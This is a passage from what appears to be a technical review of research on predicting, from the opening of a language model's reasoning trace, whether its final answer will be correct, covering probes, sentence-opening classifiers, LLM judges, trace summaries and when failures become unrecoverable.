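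The probe also helped little in choosing among finished attempts. When Qwen2.5-3B made 12 attempts per problem, picking the one with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for majority voting. Although the probe detects signs of error, the researchers could not use them to fix the reasoning. Removing the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 points.

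Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tried instead to predict whether an answer the model has just reached partway through its trace is correct. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another language model find and grade the answer in each part, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each part. The probe's AUROC was generally above 0.7 across six reasoning models and four question sets. It was above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but only 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic questions.

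Bulut points out that this study also lacks a question-only baseline and predicts that a proper control would substantially lower the reported AUROCs, though the size of the drop can't be known without running the test. But a single trace can contain both right and wrong intermediate answers, and question difficulty alone cannot distinguish between them. The probe also generalized across mathematics datasets, with an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K after training on MATH.

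Zhang and colleagues also tested the probe at points before an answer appears. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower when they applied the probe after only the first tenth of the text leading up to the answer. That text can come late in a trace, after the model has worked out other answers, so the result concerns looking ahead to the next answer rather than predicting the outcome from the start of the trace.

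Stopping the model once the probe predicted with high confidence that an intermediate answer was correct saved up to 24% of tokens without reducing accuracy.

### Movement of the hidden states

A group mainly at Microsoft tried to predict the outcome from how the hidden states move, without training a probe. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, divided each trace into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states in each. With h₁ to h_N for these averages, two of their measures are:

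net change = ‖h_N − h₁‖ / N

cumulative change = ‖h₂ − h₁‖ + ‖h₃ − h₂‖ + … + ‖h_N − h_{N−1}‖

A third measure, aligned change, is the average cosine similarity between each of these small moves and the overall move from h₁ to h_N. Correct attempts tended to have more net and aligned change and less cumulative change, meaning their hidden states moved more directly toward their final state. On full traces from three 14-billion-parameter models, the average AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.74.

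Trace length may explain part of this. A longer trace has more segments, which adds terms to the cumulative change and increases the N by which net change is divided. Since longer traces are more often wrong, both measures would predict failure to some extent even if the movement itself were uninformative. Cutting all traces at the same token removes this direct effect, and the AUROC still rose above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. However, these AUROCs pool five attempts at each question, so almost all the pairs of correct and incorrect traces they compare come from different questions.

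In the most relevant experiment, a small classifier used the measures after 2,000 tokens to pick which of five attempts at the same question to finish. This was on average 2.1 points more accurate than a majority vote over all five attempts and used 61% fewer tokens. A majority vote over five attempts is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so this suggests that the classifier chose better than chance.

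Vilas and colleagues compared the classifier's choice of attempt only with majority voting. Comparing it with a randomly chosen attempt would show how much the classifier contributed to accuracy, and finishing one random attempt would save about 80% of the tokens. Some of the gains are also tiny, since 3.3 points on AIME 2025 is one question.

### Correct or merely coherent?

A probe may detect something about an attempt other than whether it is correct. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied models that solve multi-step tasks with tools such as web services. They inserted errors into the earlier steps, then tested the probe on two kinds of next step. One was wrong but consistent with the error, while the other corrected the error and so contradicted the text before it.

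Three kinds of hidden-state probe scored at or below chance. They tended to rank a wrong step that fitted the text above a correct one that did not. A probe based on attention, meaning which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point, scored well above chance.

The test set was designed so that coherence and correctness conflicted, and the probes were trained only on examples without inserted errors. The experiment shows that a probe can confuse the two, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. It also did not involve long reasoning traces. If the effect carries over to them, a probe would score an attempt too low just as the model writes "Wait" and begins to correct itself, and too high when the model continues confidently from a mistake.

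### What a better probe might find

The null result within questions is strong, but it covers only one method, one model and one set of questions. David used only the model's last layer, and Bulut copied that method. Other layers may carry more signal. Yuan and colleagues found the strongest signal 70% to 85% of the way through the layers, while Afzal and colleagues often found it near the middle. A more flexible classifier might also help, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort.

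Easy test questions also limit the evidence. The 7-billion-parameter model had a useful mix of right and wrong attempts on only 22 of the 128 MATH problems. On harder questions, more of the failures might come from an early choice of method, which a probe could detect.

Kirin's experiment on logic questions shows that a within-question signal can exist, although that probe may have been detecting how early the answer appeared.

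Probes are also useful even without such a signal. A probe adds almost no compute to running the model, and when it runs before the first token, a system can use its score to choose which model should answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with a group of models of different sizes and reasoning efforts. On MATH, their system matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

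## Can a reader judge the opening from its text or from a summary?

Outsiders cannot obtain the hidden states that a probe needs for most commercial models, but they can use a judge that needs only the text of the trace. The best early results come from a classifier that looks at how sentences begin and ignores the mathematics, though it may succeed partly by recognizing which model wrote the trace. Language models asked to judge the trace do worse, partly because a fluent trace can follow a wrong plan without a visible error. The largest commercial developers show users only a summary of the trace, and no study appears to have measured how well a summary of an opening predicts the answer.

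### Judging by how sentences begin

Lee and colleagues collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight question sets and looked for common ways to start a sentence. They kept a three-word opening if it appeared in at least 100 traces and three question sets and used only common words. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 5,464 remaining phrases into seven groups by meaning:

| Move | Typical sentence openings |
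|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" |
| Grounding | "I need to", "the question is" |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "so perhaps" |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but let me" |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" |

The clustering used no information about which answers were right. Three language models read descriptions of the groups and sorted new passages into them. They agreed with the clustering 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

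The researchers then trained a small classifier that uses only the order of the moves, for example "grounding, constraining, inferring, backtracking". They trained it on pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question to score the right one higher, so it could not succeed by learning which questions are hard. The data covered 33,209 attempts at 586 questions from six of the sets. They used complete traces for training and tested the classifier on partial traces from questions not used in training. The table shows its within-question AUROC.

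| Share of the trace | All six sets | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.605 | 0.645 |
| 50% | 0.664 | 0.740 |
| 100% | 0.701 | 0.801 |

With the first tenth of the trace, the classifier did about as well as a count of "wait" over the whole trace, which scored 0.60. A second classifier also received the phrases themselves, and the researchers retrained it for each trace length. It scored 0.620 with 10% of the trace and 0.699 with all of it, so the exact wording added little.

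An AUROC of 0.605 is low, but even a reader who caught every mistake in the opening would score well below 1, because the final answer also depends on what the model writes later. In the earlier counting problem, two thirds of the right attempts and a quarter of the wrong ones began correctly. If we pair each right attempt with each wrong one, this reader would score the right attempt higher in 50% of pairs and tie in another 42%, for an AUROC of 0.71.

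The classifier may improve further into the trace because the most informative moves come later. Grounding dominates the early part of both successful and failed attempts, while backtracking in failed attempts peaks around the middle.

The same move can also mean different things on easy and hard questions. Lee and colleagues subtracted the share of tentative moves (the last three in the first table) from the share of assertive ones. On questions that more than two thirds of the models solved, this difference averaged 44 points in correct traces and 7.5 in incorrect ones. It predicted correctness on those questions with an AUROC of 0.76. On questions that fewer than a third solved, the AUROC was 0.48, which is about chance. Hesitation therefore suggests a wrong answer on questions that most models find easy, but is little help in predicting correctness on hard ones.

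### Recognizing the attempt or the model

In this study, a classifier could get a high within-question AUROC by recognizing the stronger models, because the attempts at each question come from 12 models, with up to five attempts per model. The earlier within-question AUROCs did not have this weakness.

Suppose a strong model gets a question right in four of five attempts and a weak one in one of five. A score that gives 1 to every attempt by the strong model and 0 to every attempt by the weak one ignores the reasoning. Yet of the 25 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, it ranks the right attempt higher in 16, lower in one and equal in eight, so its within-question AUROC is 0.80. This is the same as the earlier example of easy and hard questions, with models in place of questions.

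If every model contributes the same number of attempts, at least 11 in 12 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt compare different models. Same-model pairs are rare for the same reason that same-question pairs are rare in a pooled AUROC.

The models are also easy to tell apart. Using the moves and phrases together, Lee and colleagues identified, with 79.9% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.987, which of the 12 models had written a trace. The classifier in the table uses only the moves, so it may identify models less well, but the moves also differ between models. For instance, Kimi models use many constraining moves, and Grok-3-Mini uses many grounding ones. The researchers acknowledge that move frequencies partly reflect the habits of particular models.

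The paper, including its appendices, does not compare attempts by the same model, though the data would allow it. Training on 11 models and testing on the twelfth would also be a useful check. Without either check, the 0.605 result is not evidence that the classifier can choose between two attempts by one model, which is what early pruning usually requires. Recognizing the stronger models would not help in a system that runs several, because it is already known which model wrote each attempt.

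### Asking the model to judge its own trace

Lee and colleagues also gave each model the question and its own trace and asked whether the answer would be right. The within-question AUROC was 0.512 for complete traces and between 0.50 and 0.56 for partial ones, depending on the question set. The models tended to rate wrong attempts as correct about as often as right ones.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC has a simple form:

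AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted)

If the models answered only yes or no, a value of 0.512 means they accepted correct attempts 2.4 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, averaged over the questions.

This comparison is too uneven to support the researchers' inference that the classifier's signal comes from the structure of the trace rather than its content. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled attempts, while the models judged without training. It also applies one standard to every trace, while in a typical pair two different models judge their own work, and one may be more lenient than the other.

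Asking a model a yes-or-no question may also understate how well it can judge an opening. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiment on finished answers, the probability a model assigned to a rating of 1 distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question better than its 0-or-1 rating did. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison on openings.

### Failures with no visible error

A judge can also fail because the text contains nothing obviously wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) examined the failures of Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. A program extracted and checked every equation. In 67.1% of the failed traces, every equation was true.

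In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and answered $82. All four equations are true, but multiplying 16 by 3 makes no sense here, and the right answer is $18.

Hegde trained a detector on features of the trace, including whether its equations were true, whether it used the numbers in the question, and whether each step relied only on known values. Its AUROC was 0.741, but there was only one attempt per question, so differences in difficulty between questions may account for some of that. When the model had correctly carried out a wrong plan, the detector did worse than chance, flagging 12% of those traces compared with 18.3% of correct ones.

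The mistake about the eggs comes in the first step, so an opening would contain it, but to notice it, a judge has to solve part of the problem by working out which calculation the question needs. A check for false statements will miss the mistake, while a process reward model may catch it because it is trained on the steps of solutions.

Hegde instead tested the method behind the trace. The test turns the trace into a short program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. With eggs at $5, the program gave $205 but the model answered $450, so the test rejected the trace. The test rejected 81.4% of the failures caused by a wrong plan or a misread question, but also 45.5% of correct traces. In this form, the test cannot score an opening, because the program needs the calculation that leads to the final answer.

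Poor reasoning can also end in a correct answer. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B correctly answered a question about a psychiatric diagnosis, although its reasoning wavered between claims and objections and scored poorly for structure. The model probably recalled the diagnostic criteria. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 traces with correct answers scored very low for reasoning quality. Even a judge that graded the reasoning perfectly would mispredict whether the answer was correct in such cases.

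### How reasoning sways a judge

More text can make a judge less accurate. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten language models judge answers to factual and mathematical questions, first without the reasoning and then with it. They drew 500 questions from each of four sets. The models had to report whether they were certain the answer was correct.

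The table covers the factual questions in NaturalQuestions. Tu and colleagues report the judge's errors as shares of all answers. From those figures, we calculated the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted.

| Answers written by | Judge | Answer only: right / wrong accepted | With reasoning: right / wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% / 50% | 96% / 86% |
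| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 89% / 30% | 83% / 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% / 29% | 56% / 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 74% / 23% | 98% / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 94% / 17% | 97% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% / 12% | 78% / 63% |

Qwen3-8B accepted most wrong answers once it had read the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter with Qwen3-8B's answers, and its agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. That improvement is partly an effect of the data, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong and rejecting more of them was bound to help. By the formula above, its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.74, since it also rejected many right answers. (A stricter standard can lower this figure even if the judge has lost no information.)

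All three judges did much worse on DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.55. Tu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model writes plausible, well-organized reasoning even when its answer is wrong. If so, traces could become harder to judge from their text as the models that write them improve.

The judges did not accept answers more often when the answers were their own. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of answers when it judged them immediately after producing them, and 61.7% when it read the same kind of reasoning as an outside judge. A preference for its own answers therefore need not explain the poor results for self-judging.

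The result was similar on a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH questions. Showing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement with the answer key from 67.9% to 57.9%, and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

The experiment used complete traces and required judges to give a verdict immediately. A judge that worked through the question first might resist fluent text better. But a judge that sees only the opening has no final answer to check against its own knowledge, and the stronger judges did this check well on factual questions.

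In one part of the experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, including one about the Earth's orbit and one about the number of bones in the body, at either the start or the end of the reasoning. The answer stayed the same. This table shows the share of answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Original reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the end | Irrelevant facts at the start |
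|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 86.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 81.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 39.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The first lines influenced most judges far more than the last lines did. But when von Recum and colleagues inserted a Wikipedia paragraph into a trace, most models still solved nearly all the problems. A judge that penalizes an odd opening this heavily could reject attempts that would have reached the right answer.

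### Summaries passed between attempts

A summary might help a judge by removing the fluent style and keeping the plan. It might also remove the hesitation and small errors that the judge needs. Luo and colleagues ran the closest experiment in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, but they used summaries to help reasoning attempts rather than to judge them.

In their method, many attempts at the same question run in parallel. Every few thousand tokens, each attempt pauses and writes a summary of up to 256 tokens that covers its approach, main insights and intermediate results. A program then adds a few summaries from other attempts to each attempt's text, and the attempt continues. The program picks these summaries by how much their wording resembles the attempt's own summary, and never estimates which ones are correct.

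Exchanging summaries removed more than half of the 14-billion-parameter model's loss from bad openings. Dissimilar summaries generally helped more than similar ones. When the same model received four summaries at a time, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 64.47% to 77.29% with the least similar summaries and to 71.04% with the most similar.

In one test, all 16 attempts at each question started from the first 30% of failed attempts, and exchanging summaries still raised accuracy from 28.75% to 41.88%. The improvement therefore can't come only from attempts with bad openings learning from attempts with good ones. Some attempts may have recovered before writing their summaries, and the opening of a failed attempt may still contain sound work.

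Early summaries had more influence than late ones. QwQ-32B's attempts changed course in 13% of cases when they received summaries after 4,000 tokens, 18% after 8,000 and 6% after 24,000, according to GPT-4o, which compared the attempts before and after the summaries. On one AIME problem, the number of correct attempts rose from 8 to 20 out of 32, and no attempt changed from right to wrong.

These results show that a 256-token summary can keep enough of a partial trace to help another attempt. They don't show whether a reader could tell from the summary which attempt would succeed, because a wrong attempt can supply a useful idea, and a model can benefit from a list of alternatives without knowing which is best.

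### What users of commercial models see

For many users, a summary is all there is to judge. The developers' documentation describes these arrangements:

- **Anthropic.** According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the visible thinking text of Claude models is always a summary, and a different model writes it. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, leave the text out unless the user requests it.
- **OpenAI.** OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, but users can request a summary.
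- **Google.** Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that Gemini models generate full thoughts but the API returns only a summary, and only if the user enables it. Google elsewhere calls these summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".
- **xAI.** xAI's *Model Capabilities* describes reasoning that the company returns in encrypted form, which a program can send back to the model but a person cannot read.
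- **DeepSeek.** DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* is the exception, since its API returns the reasoning itself. For an earlier model, DeepSeek expressly allowed users to "view, display, and distill it".

Summarization also affects the evidence from sentence openings. Lee and colleagues describe all their traces as raw, but two of their 12 models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic's *extended thinking* page already said in October 2025 that Claude 4 models return summaries. A summarizer therefore probably wrote some or all of the text from these two models, and the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the summarizer's style.

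Anthropic notes that in summaries for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. Those lines may show more of the original reasoning than a passage of the same length from the middle.

Summaries can be terse. In one example in Anthropic's documentation, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary consists of the method's name, three divisions and the result. It contains no "wait" or "let me check", so a classifier based on sentence openings would have almost no cues to use. A judge that checks the method could still use the summary.

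### How to test summaries of openings

No published study appears to have scored summaries of partial traces against the correctness of the final answers. An open model would suit such a test, because the experimenter needs the raw trace for comparison:

1. Choose questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and sample many attempts at each. Using one model prevents the judge from gaining by recognizing a stronger one.
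2. Cut every trace after the same number of tokens, such as 512 or 2,048, and set aside any that have already stated an answer.
3. Have a second model summarize each prefix in at most 256 tokens, without access to the rest of the trace or the answer key.
4. Give a judge the question with either the raw prefix or the summary, and ask for a probability that the attempt will succeed.
5. Compare the within-question AUROCs of the two versions, and repeat the comparison after correcting for the length of the full trace.

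A strong summarizer may notice a mistake and correct it or point it out, in which case the judge would be reading the summarizer's opinion of the attempt. If the model summarizes its own attempt, as in Luo and colleagues' method, it may use the 256 tokens to do more of the problem. A second judge could compare each summary with its prefix and mark any claim that the prefix does not contain.

Sampling continuations from each prefix would show how much the chance of success depends on the opening. If continuations from every prefix succeed equally often, the opening doesn't predict success, and no judge can beat an AUROC of 0.5 in the long run. If success rates differ but the judge has a poor AUROC on both the raw prefix and the summary, it is missing something that affects the outcome. If its AUROC is good on the raw prefix but poor on the summary, the summarizer removed the useful information.

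The test would need many attempts. Bulut's 5,632 attempts at 22 problems gave AUROC intervals of about ±0.03 at most positions, so a test of that size could detect an AUROC of 0.60 but might miss one of 0.52.

Outsiders could run a weaker version of this test on commercial models, because Anthropic and Google can send summaries while the model is still working. They could score the first part of each summary before the answer arrives. But they could not compare the summary with the raw text, cut it at a known point in the trace, or sample continuations, so they could not tell whether a poor result was due to the opening or the summary.

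## How much of the trace is needed, and which failures show early?

On competition mathematics, the first 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of a trace barely help predict which attempts at a question will succeed, and the first 4,000 help only a little. Some studies report much stronger signals after a few hundred tokens, but those signals come from short solutions and from comparisons across different questions. The opening also can't show an error that happens three quarters of the way through an attempt, and if the model can never solve the question, every attempt fails regardless of how it starts.

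### Signal along the trace

Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026) give the most detailed within-question curve in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*. They sampled 512 attempts by Qwen3-8B at each question in four sets of competition mathematics. At every token they measured self-certainty, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. They then subtracted the question's average at the same position to remove the effect of question difficulty.

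At the start, right and wrong attempts had almost the same self-certainty. A gap appeared at about 2,000 tokens, widened until about 12,000, and grew again over the last 4,000 tokens of the traces. The average trace had roughly 18,500 tokens, so the gap appeared about a tenth of the way through. (The appendix gives an average of 2,100, which is probably a misprint, since the curve runs well past 12,000.)

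The table shows within-question AUROCs for self-certainty at the beginning and end of the traces.

| Model | Questions | First 4,096 tokens | Last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics | 0.547 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.536 | 0.581 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B | Competition mathematics | 0.519 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.528 | 0.581 |

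The early signal is weak but probably real. Over the first 4,000 tokens, higher self-certainty correlated with correct answers on about 75% of the questions, and the correlation was statistically significant on 21 of 55. But with 512 attempts per question, a correlation of only 0.09 is significant. The curve also fits the earlier null results, since Zhou and colleagues looked at the first 1,000 tokens and Bulut at the first 512.

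The later rise may reflect how far along the attempts are more than how good they are. Correct attempts are usually shorter, so by token 10,000 more of them than of the incorrect ones will have found an answer and started checking it. A model is probably more certain when it repeats a result than when it searches for one. The later part of the curve also excludes attempts that have already ended.

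Pooled curves also tend to rise toward the end. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve each GSM8K question once, in numbered steps, and recorded the hidden state just before each step. The change in the hidden state over the first step predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.63. The change over the last step, combined with the state just before the answer, gave an average of 0.83, and 0.87 at the best layer. The model had finished reasoning by then, so the higher figure is only weak evidence of how well correctness can be predicted early.

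*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) separated the effect of position from the effect of having more text by using windows of 64 tokens at different points in the trace. The researchers sampled 128 attempts per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They used a small neural network to predict whether each attempt was correct from the model's certainty within a window. Windows nearer the end generally gave a higher pooled AUROC. However, the last windows include the answer itself, and the researchers counted positions back from the end of the trace, which a system cannot do while the model is still generating.

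### Why 300 tokens can be early or late

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer et al., 2026) predicts whether an answer is correct from the level of the model's uncertainty in the early, middle and late parts of the trace and from how steadily that uncertainty falls. Across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.807 with full traces and 0.801 with the first 300 tokens. Each model attempted each question once, so these AUROCs compare traces from different questions and may largely reflect question difficulty.

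But a 300-token prefix would contain the whole of a typical GSM8K solution. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that 400 worked solutions to GSM8K problems averaged 264 tokens. It also found that 1,920 AIME 2026 traces by the reasoning model Nemotron-3-Super averaged 13,025 tokens, so the same prefix would contain only 2.3% of a typical AIME trace.

The best full-trace result in Grünefeld and colleagues' study came from Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which writes ordinary worked solutions. If its solutions were of typical length, most had ended by token 300. The study's two reasoning models probably wrote longer traces, and their AUROCs also rose with more of the trace, so finished solutions may not fully explain the result. The result does not carry over well to other tasks. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the same method's full-trace AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across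 models, and the early results were noisier than on GSM8K.

### Cutting by tokens or by percentage

A system that evaluates a trace while it is being generated has to measure the prefix in tokens, because it can't locate a percentage cut until the trace ends. Percentage cuts can also make a prefix look more informative than it is, because the prefix's length is proportional to the length of the full trace, which predicts correctness. For example, the first 10% of a 5,000-token trace is 500 tokens, and the first 10% of a 20,000-token trace is 2,000. A classifier can also infer length from the number of sentences or moves in the prefix. This may have helped Lee and colleagues' classifier of sentence openings, which they tested on percentage cuts.

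Fixed token counts have a different weakness. At token 2,000, an attempt that will take 8,000 tokens is a quarter finished, while one that will take 20,000 is a tenth finished. The shorter attempt may score higher because it is further along, even if the longer one is just as sound so far.

The right number of tokens depends on the task and the model, so a developer would have to set it from earlier traces. For Nemotron-3-Super on AIME 2026, 2,000 tokens would be about 15% of an average trace.

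### When success goes out of reach

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted failed attempts by the point at which the model could no longer recover. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. After every second step of at least 400 tokens, they sampled 8 or 16 continuations to estimate the success rate V. They then took the best success rate at that cut or any later one:

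B(t) = max V(t′) over all cuts t′ ≥ t

An attempt counts as lost at the first cut where B is 0.1 or less. This gives three types of failure:

- In a capability gap, the attempt is lost before the model writes anything.
- An attempt lost partway can still succeed at first, but becomes unrecoverable at some later step.
- A near miss stays recoverable at every cut but ends in a wrong answer.

Capability gaps were the most common type of failure for both models, and fewer than half of the failed attempts were ever recoverable. In a capability gap, an early score can at best indicate that the question is too hard. It can't help choose among attempts, because nearly all of them fail. In a near miss, there is little for an early score to detect, because continuations from the opening still sometimes succeed.

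Attempts that went wrong partway usually did so late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Their openings might still show signs of trouble.

These figures probably place the loss too late. One success in eight continuations is enough to count an attempt as recoverable, and a prefix with a true success rate of only 5% would produce at least one about a third of the time. Because B depends on every later cut, one lucky continuation near the end moves the recorded loss to that point, though the mistake that ruins the attempt may come much earlier. Chen and colleagues found 44% of wrong commitments in the first fifth of the trace, which is compatible with a late loss if models often have several chances to correct a mistake.

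The hidden states were a poor guide to these types of failure. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict final correctness and applied it at the end of each trace. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 81% of the attempts lost partway as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. A probe that misses such failures in a complete trace is unlikely to detect them from the opening. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, ranked the two types in the opposite order, so the result depends heavily on how the probe is trained.

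They also tried to find the step at which the attempt was lost. Their baseline rule always picked the step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. For the smaller model, a probe given the complete trace failed to beat this rule in all ten runs, although an average of five such probes did beat it under one of two training setups. The only kind of probe they tested on the larger model did worse than the rule. The labels come from few continuations, so label noise may hide some of what the probes detect.

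### Committed and persistent failures

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by when uncertainty best predicts them. In a committed failure, the model starts following a wrong line of reasoning early and stays on it, so uncertainty in an early part of the trace should predict failure better than uncertainty over the full trace. The full trace should predict best in a persistent failure, where uncertainty stays high throughout.

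They tested this on 23 combinations of model and question set, a few of which covered only one difficulty level. Each model attempted each question once. A classifier used ten measures of uncertainty, taken over either the first 128 to 2,048 tokens or the full trace. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which measures how well a score picks out failures. A random score has a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate. Early windows did better in 14 combinations, and the full trace in most of the other nine.

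In the committed group, the best early window beat the full trace by an average of only 0.013. All 14 combinations showed this advantage, which proves little because the researchers put them in the group because they had it. Picking the best of up to six windows also produces small advantages by chance.

Even a real advantage would not show that the model had committed to a wrong path, because the classifier uses averages and peaks. An early burst of uncertainty affects an average over 500 tokens more than one over 10,000, and the later text may still contain useful information that averaging hides.

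Agreement between attempts predicted correctness better than uncertainty in a single attempt for all three models that Thoria and colleagues tested, including one they had classed as committed. They sampled 15 attempts per GPQA-Diamond question, and agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for single-attempt uncertainty. If committed models kept repeating the same wrong answer, agreement should be a poor guide to their correctness.

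Neither the model nor the task alone determines which of the two labels applies. GPT-OSS-20B was in the committed group on MATH and programming problems but in the persistent group on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. Someone using a new combination of model and task would have to measure where the signal is strongest before choosing a cutoff.

### Failures that another attempt can fix

A model may fail by bad luck on a question it can solve. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,423 programming, mathematics and science problems that small models had failed at least once. It compared ordinary retries with several changes to how the model picks tokens, such as adding randomness at one uncertain point or blending its predictions with those of an earlier version of the model.

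For 43% of the problems, retrying was enough. For another 37%, retries succeeded at most half the time and one of the changes did at least five points better. Neither retrying nor any of the changes worked for the remaining 20%.

Three measures based on token probabilities partly predicted which problems retries would solve. Retries rescued 65.1% of the problems in one group that the measures picked out and 39.6% in another. The measures were less useful for choosing a remedy, since choosing one for each group rescued 891 problems and retries alone rescued 860. They also come from complete failed attempts, so they give no early warning about a single attempt.

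Hegde measured how often visible errors in short solutions come at the start. About a third of Llama-2-7B-chat's failures on GSM8K contained a false equation, and in 51.6% of those it was in the first step. A program that checks arithmetic could therefore catch about 17% of all failures after one step. A trace with no false equation may still start well and use the wrong calculation later, so Hegde's conclusion that at most 16% of failures begin with sound work worth keeping is too strong.

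### Early warning on logic puzzles

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested early warning of failures on Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. They chose puzzles that each model solved between 30% and 90% of the time. A program labelled every sentence by its function, such as planning or checking, and flagged a trace when its pattern of labels differed too much from those of the model's own correct traces.

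| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | none |

For the two smaller models, the score rose above chance only near the end of the trace, so the warning came late in the reasoning, though still before the answer. The share of wrong traces flagged is hard to interpret without the share of correct traces flagged, because even a correct trace has many chances to cross the threshold.

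Wrong traces by Llama3-8B were about half as long as correct traces by Qwen3-14B on the same puzzles, but some of that difference comes from the models' styles. When the researchers compared Llama3-8B with Llama3-70B, the wrong traces were still more repetitive, but the difference in length did not recur. In competition mathematics, wrong attempts tend to be longer. A warning rule that flags long traces could therefore work on one task and fail on another.

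Some failures came from using the wrong method. On puzzles with no solution, the models often kept testing assignments instead of deriving a contradiction. A prompt that told Llama3-70B to split the puzzle into cases and look for contradictions raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 85.0%. The researchers checked only the verdict on these puzzles, so part of the gain may come from the model being more willing to answer "unsatisfiable". In principle, the start of a trace could reveal a wrong method, because the model usually chooses its method before most of the reasoning.

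### How often a false premise survives

A false premise at the start of a trace is a useful warning only if the model seldom corrects it. Wang and colleagues had a jury of four language models list the defects in the 1,920 AIME traces mentioned above. Of the 3,384 defects listed, 927 (27.4%) were long stretches of reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected, and 111 (3.3%) were errors that the model did correct.

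The jurors were asked to list defects and may have left out many errors that the model had already fixed, so their counts don't establish that false premises survive eight times in nine. Nobody checked whether the jurors' descriptions were correct, and the counts don't show where in the trace each premise first appeared.

A defect also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. The jury found an average of 4.86 defects in traces with wrong answers and 0.99 in traces with right ones. Even with the complete trace, it flagged about a third of the right traces along with 97% of the wrong ones. A judge that dropped every attempt with a suspicious premise would lose many correct answers.

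### Where early signals are strong, weak or untested

The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

| Condition | Models | Early signal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first 300 tokens | Five models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Strong across questions, but many solutions are nearly complete | Pooled AUROC up to 0.801 |
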